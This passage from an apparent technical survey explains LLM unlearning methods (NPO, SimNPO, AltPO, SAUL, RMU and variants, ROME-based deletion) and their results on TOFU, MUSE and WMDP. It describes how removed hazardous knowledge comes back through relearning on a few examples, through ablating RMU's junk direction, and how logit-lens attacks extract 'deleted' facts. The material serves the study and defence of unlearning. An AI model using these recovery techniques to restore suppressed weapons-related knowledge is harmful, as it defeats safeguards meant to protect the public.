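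On the 10% task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 increased utility, as expected, but it also unexpectedly increased forget quality. Raising the weight further, to 5, lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The model would then produce a normal sentence with the wrong name or place in it, as a retrained model does.

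### What a small weight does not show

When $W$ is close to 0, NPO has nearly stopped changing the model for that example. This means only that one recorded answer to one recorded question has become much less likely than it was in the original model. The formula doesn't include the retrained model, so $W$ can approach 0 before, or long after, the answer becomes as unlikely as retraining would make it. The calculation of $r$ also doesn't include answers in different words.

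The weight also applies to the answer as a whole. Suppose a 20-token answer ends in Ana Ruiz's number, and NPO makes 15 ordinary tokens ten times less likely while barely changing the probability of the digits. Then $r$ is $10^{-15}$ and $W$ is 0.06, so the push on the digits almost disappears too. Someone who supplied the opening words of the answer might still get the number. The example is invented, but NPO is likely to suppress tokens unevenly at first because, as with GA, the push is weakest on tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability.

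Results on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books, show the same gap between wording and facts. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, applied NPO with a retain loss to a Llama-2-7B model trained on BBC news. They also tested SimNPO, their own variant. The scores below measure how much of the articles' wording the model reproduces and how well it answers questions about their content:

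| Score | Original model | NPO | SimNPO | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the forget set | 58.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 20.8 |
| Knowledge of the forget set | 62.9 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 33.3 |
| Knowledge of the retain set | 54.3 | 37.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 |

NPO reduced the model's reproduction of the articles' wording far below the retrained model's level but left most of the knowledge in place. It removed more knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep than of those it was supposed to forget. This is nearly the opposite of what someone wants when they ask for a fact about themselves to be erased.

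*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes three depths of removal: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, which it defines as equivalence to a retrained model. It finds that none of the method families it reviews achieves true forgetting. NPO's loss is a function of output probabilities, so it acts directly only on behaviour.

Pushing on every token also damages the rest of the model. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, saw NPO's utility on TOFU's 5% task fall from 0.76 to 0.11. Fan, Liu and colleagues measured a fall only from 0.62 to 0.57 on the same task with a retain loss, so the size of the damage depends heavily on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT mark which words in each answer carried the unwanted information, and applied NPO to those alone. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model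 also forgot ordinary words that NPO no longer targeted. They blame the rise in rival tokens' scores, which GA also causes. Their replacement, targeted preference optimisation, therefore compares the unwanted tokens' raw scores $z$ instead of their probabilities:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \cdot \text{mean}\big(z^{\text{ref}} - z^{\theta}\big)\right).$$

It adds ordinary training on the remaining words of the answer. On TOFU it kept much more utility than NPO at a comparable forget quality.

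### SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues trace several of NPO's weaknesses to its use of the original model as its reference. At the start $r$ is 1 for every example, so all get the same weight however well the model has memorised them. NPO therefore behaves like GA for roughly the first pass, and the model loses utility early. They also found that NPO forgot unevenly. On TOFU's 5% task, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers, 0.58 on the shorter half, and close to zero on the answers the model had memorised most strongly.

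Simply deleting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the gradient would turn NPO back into GA. SimNPO instead replaces the ratio with the answer's own log-probability divided by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The margin $\gamma$ is usually 0, and larger values force stricter forgetting at the cost of utility. Write $\bar{p} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ for the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer. With $\gamma = 0$, the weight on GA's gradient becomes

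$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2\bar{p}^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta}}.$$

The factor $1/|y|$ stops long answers from dominating, since the gradient of an answer is a sum over its tokens. The second factor shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely in absolute terms. Its exponent acts on a per-token average, so SimNPO needs a larger $\beta$ than NPO to shrink the gradient by the same amount. At $\bar{p} = 0.01$ the factor is 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.02 with $\beta = 1$.

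With Llama-2-7B-chat on the 5% task, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 against NPO's 0.79, and a utility of 0.58 against 0.57. Both utility scores are close to the original model's 0.62, although answers on the retain set got much worse. Their overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.47 under NPO and to 0.54 under SimNPO. Model utility combines nine scores, and some of the others, such as the probability of correct answers about real authors, rose slightly.

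SimNPO drops the original model from the loss, which also removes what kept NPO close to that model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often drifts far from the original model and that its utility falls steeply even with a retain loss. This conflicts with the results on TOFU and MUSE, where SimNPO kept slightly more utility than NPO, and suggests that the advantage does not hold on every task.

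### AltPO

NPO trains a model to avoid certain answers without training it on replacements. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found that models unlearned with NPO often answered questions about the forget set with nonsense, or contradicted the question by changing the name of the author it asked about. The forget quality metric doesn't detect these failures because it compares the probabilities of prepared sentences and doesn't evaluate the text the model generates.

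AltPO puts a preferred answer back into the DPO loss. The researchers prompt the original model to rewrite each forget-set answer $y$ with different facts, which gives a plausible alternative $y_a$, and then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log r_a - \beta \log r\big) + w\, \mathcal{L}(\text{retain set}),$$

where $r_a$ is the ratio $r$ computed for the alternative instead of the true answer, and $w$ sets the strength of the retain loss. They generate several alternatives for each question, because a model trained on one would learn to state it with confidence.

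To measure what forget quality misses, Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer about a forgotten author was sensible and consistent with the question. These are the results for forgetting 10% of the authors:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
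| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO passed the standard test comfortably, although most of its answers made no sense. This is a privacy problem as well as a quality problem, because a retrained model would write fluent sentences about the forgotten authors. If a model breaks down on one particular name, a reader can infer that somebody removed data about that person. A classifier trained to spot gibberish could tell NPO's answers from the retrained model's with a p-value of about $10^{-13}$, compared with 0.92 for AltPO.

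However, AltPO trains the model on false statements. This is harmless when the author is invented, but for a real person the alternative answers would be made-up facts about them. Mekala and colleagues propose filtering out low-confidence answers when the model is in use, but this would leave the invented facts in the weights.

### A sharp minimum

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures how the prediction loss on the forget set changes when an NPO model's weights are moved slightly in two random directions. The loss was high at the unlearned model, as intended, but changed steeply close by. Training had ended in a sharp minimum of the loss that NPO minimises, where a small change to the weights can undo the unlearning.

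They tested this by training an unlearned Zephyr-7B-beta a little further on a few forget-set examples. They then measured its score on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge in which guessing scores 25%. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the original Zephyr model scores 64%.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Score after unlearning | After one pass over 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
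|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% |
| NPO with random smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

Sixty examples were enough to bring the score under plain NPO back to about where it started. The last three rows are attempts to flatten the minimum. Weight averaging combines saved copies of the model from different points in training, and random smoothing averages the forget loss over small random changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the most harmful small change instead:

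$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the NPO loss, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, $\lambda$ balances the two and $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. At each step the software approximates the worst $\delta$ by moving a distance $\rho$ along the gradient of $\ell_f$, then updates the weights using the gradient computed there. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, which favours flat regions of the loss.

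SAM slowed the recovery without preventing it. After three passes over 20 examples, the model scored 41%, against 63% for plain NPO. A $\rho$ of 0.001 gave little protection, while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

The plot of the loss is weak evidence on its own, because it covers only two random directions out of billions and further training can move the weights in a different one. The stronger evidence is that all the flattening methods made recovery harder. SAM also helped RMU and GA with a retain loss, so sharpness is not unique to NPO. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), which pairs SAM with gradient ascent, found that SAM generally kept the loss flatter, although ordinary training gave a flatter loss on one of the forget sets.

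Choi and colleagues measured a high price for the SAM remedy: an MMLU score of 41%, down from 58% for the original model. Most of that loss may come from NPO itself, which scored only 44% without SAM in the earlier experiments. Their own method, SAUL, adds an explicit stopping rule. The developer sets a threshold $\alpha$, and training minimises the retain loss subject to a forget-set loss of at least $\alpha$. A multiplier $\lambda$ controls the pressure to forget, and the software updates it at each step:

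$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\alpha - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}})\big),$$

where $\mu$ sets how fast it reacts. The pressure rises while the forget-set loss is below $\alpha$ and can fall to exactly zero once the loss stays above it, whereas NPO's weight only approaches zero. SAUL also applies SAM to both the forget and the retain loss. On WMDP it kept an MMLU score of 54% with the hazardous-knowledge scores close to chance.

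A developer still has to choose $\alpha$. The natural choice would be the retrained model's loss on the forget set, but a developer can't know that loss without retraining. When Choi and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books from a Llama-2 model, its score on questions about them fell to 0.8. A retrained model scored 28.9, presumably because other text also mentions the books. They caution that resistance to small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to adversarial prompts or attempts at recovery.

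## Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)

GA and NPO lower the probability of particular text. RMU instead changes the model's activations on text about an unwanted subject, so that the later layers receive little usable information. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU as a way to keep models from helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A developer needs only a sample of documents on the subject, not a list of the facts to remove.

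### The two losses

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running vector for that token. The developer picks one layer, $\ell$, and draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, which stays the same for the whole run. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for the same activation in the original model. The forget loss measures how far the activations on forget-set text are from a multiple of $u$:

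$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right].$$

The retain loss measures how far the activations on retain-set text have moved from where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain set}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2\right].$$

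Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $c$ sets the length of the target vector in the forget loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. Neither loss involves predicting the next token. Both are squared distances, so the total can't fall below zero, whereas GA's loss has no lower bound.

For Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7 with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. For the larger Yi-34B, they used layer 15 with $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$. The software updates only the MLPs in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, which saves memory. MLPs are the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and Li and colleagues regard them as the place where the model stores knowledge. To remove two subjects, the software alternates between them.

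The direction of $u$ seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards those a novice in the subject might have. Further experiments showed that it worked by making the activation vectors longer, so the researchers replaced the novice direction with a random one. The random directions resemble each other because the entries of $u$ lie between 0 and 1 before scaling. The cosine between two independent draws is about 0.75, whereas it would be near 0 if positive and negative entries were equally likely.

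### What the later layers receive

If training fully succeeded, every token of a hazardous passage would have the same activation, $c\,u$, at layer $\ell$. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the actual activation as $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers together, $J$ for the matrix of their first derivatives at $c\,u$, and $W$ for the matrix that turns the last layer's output into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores for the next token are then approximately

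$$W g(c\,u) + W J \epsilon.$$

The first term is the same for every hazardous question, so only the second can depend on what the user asked. On four-option questions, the model's choices then have little to do with the question, and its accuracy falls to about 25%. In open-ended answers, no continuation is much more likely than the others, and the text is wrong or meaningless.

Dang and colleagues checked this on 3,260 hazardous questions by recording the highest token score at each of the first 30 steps of the answer. These scores were generally lower in the RMU model than in the original model. However, their derivation treats $\epsilon$ as random noise. If $\epsilon$ still contains part of the original activation, information about the question and its answer may remain in the model, but too weakly represented for the later layers to use.

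This can happen because in models like Zephyr each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. Suppose RMU leaves the original activation intact and adds a vector five times as long at right angles to it. Rescaling then shrinks the original part to about a fifth of its former size.

### WMDP and the original results

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of over 200,000 US dollars. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover related knowledge, such as techniques an attacker would need first. The software reads the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the letter with the highest score as the model's answer.

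RMU did not train on these questions. The biology forget set contained research papers that the question writers had used, and the cybersecurity forget set contained passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, measured general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
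|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr. None brought the biology score below 43.8%, and each lowered the MMLU score by at least 6.9 points. Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions from the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the effect extended beyond the published questions.

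The small change in the MMLU average hides large losses in the subjects closest to the forget set. These are Zephyr's scores:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% |

RMU reduced accuracy on MMLU's virology questions to chance, although those questions are introductory. A model that had never read the forget-set papers would probably still know some virology from textbooks and encyclopaedias, so RMU removed more knowledge than retraining without those papers would. WMDP doesn't measure this excess, because it includes no retrained model for comparison and treats the lowest score as the best.

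The choice of retain set partly explains the loss. Li and colleagues had prepared a retain set of harmless biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, since similar text tended to reteach the model the unwanted knowledge. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, also used Wikitext when they applied RMU to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model's biology score fell from 58.6% to 31.5%, with no loss on the four MMLU subjects they tested, which were mostly far from biology. They warn that with this retain set, RMU may have treated all biology as dangerous.

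### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and varied the target layer of Zephyr from the third to the last. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. Activations get longer from layer to layer. In the early layers they started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers they were already longer than 6.5, and their length hardly changed, so the forget loss did not converge. Training probably failed to shorten them because the trained layers would have had to cancel what earlier layers had written, which differs from token to token. Lengthening activations is easier because the trained layers can add the same vector to every token.

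Adaptive RMU therefore sets the target length in proportion to the length of the activation in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\, \big\lVert h_\theta(x) - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert\,u \big\rVert^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of $x$. Dang and colleagues chose $\beta = 5$ after trying four values. When they averaged over layers 11 to 31, adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by 15.6 points more than RMU on biology and 9.6 points more on cybersecurity. At layer 7, where RMU already worked, the gain was smaller: biology fell to 23.7% instead of 28.8%, and MMLU to 55.0% instead of 56.8%. A developer still has to tune $\beta$, but not a separate $c$ for every layer.

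A larger $c$ aligns the activations more closely with $u$ and lowers WMDP accuracy faster, but eventually it causes a large drop on MMLU.

### How much of the knowledge remains

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the activations of the original Zephyr with those of Li and colleagues' RMU version on hazardous prompts. The two models' activations were nearly the same up to the target layer, where the RMU model's activations suddenly became much longer and pointed in a different direction. Arditi and Chughtai conclude that RMU mostly works by adding a large "junk" vector when the text is hazardous.

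They estimated the direction of this vector, $\hat{u}$, by subtracting one model's average activation from the other's at the last token of the prompts, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. They then removed both directions from the RMU model's activations. For a single direction, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}.$$

The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. Applied to Li and colleagues' scores, those recoveries correspond to roughly 54% and 35% correct.

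The forget loss makes such a shallow solution likely. Suppose $c = 5$ and the original activation has length 1 and is at right angles to $u$. The squared distance to the target starts at $1 + 25 = 26$. If the model adds $5u$ to the activation, this falls to 1, so training has removed 96% of the loss while leaving the original activation intact. Training would have to erase the original activation to remove the last 4%.

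But the repaired model did not recover everything. When Arditi and Chughtai asked about a drug-resistance mutation in influenza, the original model named one, the RMU model produced "The" and blank lines, and the repaired model answered fluently that no such mutation was known. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU reuses neurons. Li and colleagues' code changes only what the MLP neurons output, not what activates them, so neurons that used to output useful information in response to hazardous text may now output junk. If so, removing the junk does not restore the useful information. Their first attempts to test this were inconclusive.

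Li and colleagues had found signs of deeper removal. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a layer's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because a probe can miss information that the model's later layers could use. Li and colleagues also wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

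One of the WMDP authors replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the paper mainly concerned attackers who can use or fine-tune a model through a company's interface but can't alter its activations. The same author was no longer sure whether RMU should count as unlearning. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* found RMU robust to reworded questions, so the method may still keep answers from such attackers. RMU is not enough for an erasure request, because information that can be recovered by subtracting one vector was still in the weights.

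Feng, Xu and colleagues raise a more general objection in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They found that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model, so a high score afterwards does not prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. This objection applies to tests that train the model further. It is a weak objection to Arditi and Chughtai's work, because their two directions came from a handful of prompts and could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions.

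Another possible explanation is that unlearned models only refuse to answer. The informal study *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal in models unlearned with RMU, NPO and four other methods. It found a clean one only in the variant ILU-RMU, where removing it cut refusals from 98% to 0%.

### Forget-set words as triggers

RMU can also spoil answers to harmless questions. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. The correct option stayed in place, so a model with its general knowledge intact should have answered about as well as before. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19% under RMU, 30% under adaptive RMU, and 28% or 51% under NPO,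 depending on the retain loss.

They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which somebody trains a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears in its input. The forget loss moves the activations of every token in a hazardous passage to the same target, and the easiest way for the model to do this is to react to words typical of such passages. Those words then have the same effect in other text. Larger values of $c$ made the damage worse. Since deeper layers need a larger $c$, this is a reason to apply RMU to an early layer.

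Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little noise to the original model's activations before the retain loss uses them as targets. This makes the unlearned model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by forget-set words. It restored 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 82% for adaptive RMU, with little change in WMDP and MMLU scores. Dang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, but by their formula, the noise has at most a one-half probability of cancelling a trigger's effect. They state that the noise does not erase the underlying knowledge.

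If the forget set consists of pages about Ana Ruiz, the likely triggers are "Ana" and "Ruiz". The model might then fail on a question that mentions her in a list, or on a question about someone else called Ruiz.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, argue that RMU damages related knowledge because it disturbs every component of the activation alike. Their version, SRMU, first compares average activations on the forget and retain sets and gives each component an importance between 0 and 1. The target then becomes $c\,(V \odot I)$, where $V$ is a random list of plus and minus ones, $I$ is the list of importances, and $\odot$ multiplies them component by component. With Wikitext as the retain set, they obtained these scores on Zephyr-7B:

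| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| SRMU | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |

These differences are small. A score near 25% on 1,273 biology questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues say SRMU's main advantage is on retain sets that share much of their vocabulary with the forget set, where they report that the older versions collapse.

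Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, replace both squared distances with one minus the cosine, so that only the direction of an activation counts and not its length. They also let the software adjust $\alpha$ during training. Their score for the result multiplies forgetting by general knowledge, both corrected for guessing, and higher is better:

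| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.00 means the model's general knowledge fell to chance level. RMU clearly helped only on Mistral-7B, from which Zephyr was made, and barely changed the score on the other three models. Better settings might have improved those results, but RMU's success on Zephyr evidently does not carry over to other models without new tuning.

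The good results of the cosine version may be compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that CUT worked by making activations longer, though the two seem to conflict. Later layers rescale their input, so a long junk vector does damage by changing the direction of the whole activation. A cosine loss changes the direction without the extra length.

Khoriaty and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many components that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and leave the model's weights unchanged. When components typical of hazardous biology become active, their method sets a component linked to refusal to a fixed value. Gemma's biology score fell to 27.2%, lower than under RMU, but its score on the retained subjects dropped from 57.1% to 53.5%. Anyone who has the weights can skip this step. RMU remains a common point of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting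 from Utility* (2026) reports that its projection method, UUE, reached lower WMDP scores than RMU on Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Removing one person instead of a subject

Nearly all of this evidence comes from removing a subject area and testing the model with multiple-choice questions. Erasing Ana Ruiz's telephone number means removing one fact among millions of the same kind, and RMU is poorly suited to that because of how language models process text.

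A model processes text from left to right, so the activation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The subject of a virology paper is usually clear within a few words. But in "For questions about the software, contact Ana Ruiz", the activations of the first six words are the same whoever's name follows. The forget loss still pushes them towards $c\,u$, and any such change also spoils the same opening on other people's pages. The retain loss prevents this only if the retain set contains such pages. Adding them makes the retain set more like the forget set, and in Li and colleagues' experiments RMU worked less well when the two sets were more alike.

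*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) comes closest to testing RMU on personal data. This entry in a research competition used adaptive RMU to unlearn factual knowledge, and it reports competitive performance on a model with 7 billion parameters. Ranking well against other entries doesn't show that the facts were removed from the model's weights.

A low score on questions about a person would also be ambiguous. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter on TOFU that withholds any answer containing a forgotten author's name. The filter blocked 92% to 100% of the answers about those authors and none of the correct answers about the others, without changing the model's weights. To the extent that RMU works by detecting a name and disrupting the output, it does the same job as this filter, with more risk to the model's other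 knowledge.

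## Rank-one model editing (ROME) used for deletion

ROME changes one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a new answer to a question about one subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a theory of where language models store facts. They write a fact as a triple of a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in the city of) and an object (Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Deleting a fact, unlike correcting it, requires removing the old object without a new one to put in its place.

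### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the place of storage with a technique they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the software saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
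3. In the restored run, the software adds the same noise but puts back one saved activation, for one token at one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The *indirect effect* of that activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where restoring an activation recovers the right answer.

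Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there. At the last token of the name, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points, while attention, which carries information between tokens, accounted for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

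*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) found the same two sites in Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor MLPs.

### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns a token's activation into a longer vector $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into the vector $Wk$, which the MLP adds to the token's activation. Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value stored under it. $W$ can store many such pairs, but only approximately.

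To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$ while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, they minimise the total squared error on the existing pairs subject to $W'k_* = v_*$. The solution is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank one" means. The software obtains the three ingredients as follows:

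- For $k_*$, the model reads the subject's name after 50 short random openings, and the software averages the keys at the last token of the name.
- For $v_*$, the software searches by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty holds the model's predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The weights do not change during this search.
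- $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the existing keys, records how often the components of the keys are large together. The software estimates it once from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### A worked example

Let the keys and values have two components, let $C$ be the identity matrix, and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

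Before the edit, $k_*$ returns $(2, 0)$. The denominator of $\Lambda$ is 1, so $\Lambda = (0,1) - (2,0) = (-2, 1)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $k_*$ returns $(0, 1)$, as intended. The key $(0, 1)$ is at right angles to $k_*$ and still returns $(0, 3)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ partly overlaps with $k_*$, and its value changes from $(1.2, 2.4)$ to $(0, 3)$. In a real model, such a key might belong to another person with a similar name.

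The matrix $C$ limits this damage for keys common in ordinary text. Suppose the two components are often large together, so that both off-diagonal entries of $C$ are 0.5. The output for the mixed key then moves only to $(0.8, 2.6)$, but the output for the key $(0, 1)$, which the first edit did not change, moves from $(0, 3)$ to $(1, 2.5)$.

### How well ROME replaces facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. An edit counts as successful if it makes the false object more probable than the true one.

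| Measure | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that succeeded on the original prompt | 100% | 99.9% |
| Edits that succeeded on reworded prompts | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Similar subjects for which the true object stayed ahead | 78.1% → 75.4% | 83.0% → 78.9% |

The success scores for ROME edits compare the probability of the new object with that of the true object, so an edit can score perfectly even if the true object remains the model's second choice. That is harmless when the edit is meant to correct a fact, but not when it is meant to delete somebody's address.

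### From replacing a fact to deleting it

An editor that replaces facts becomes one that deletes them when the developer changes the target of the search for $v_*$. The update formula stays the same. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, compared several targets, including these:

- *Empty response*: make the model answer "dummy" or "I don't know".
- *Fact erasure*: minimise the probability of the old object, with no replacement. GA lowers the same probability by changing the weights directly, whereas here the search changes only the vector $v_*$.
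- *Error injection*: make the model give a specific false answer. Patil and colleagues included this for comparison, since nobody would want a model to answer sensitive questions with falsehoods.

None of these targets refers to a retrained model.

### Extracting "deleted" facts from GPT-J

Patil and colleagues count a deletion as failed if an attacker can produce a short list of $B$ candidates that contains the answer. They allow more than one guess for three reasons. An attacker may be able to check guesses, as with a password. A harasser can write to several possible email addresses at once. And someone who asked for their work address to be removed would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared among ten candidates.

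They took 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, all with answers of a single token, and deleted them one at a time by applying ROME to layer 6. Two of their attacks use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of an intermediate layer and so shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. With $B = 20$, the attacks worked as follows:

- *Head projection* collects the four highest-scoring tokens at each of layers 17 to 21.
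- *Probability delta* collects the tokens whose probability rises most from one layer to the next, two from each of ten layers.
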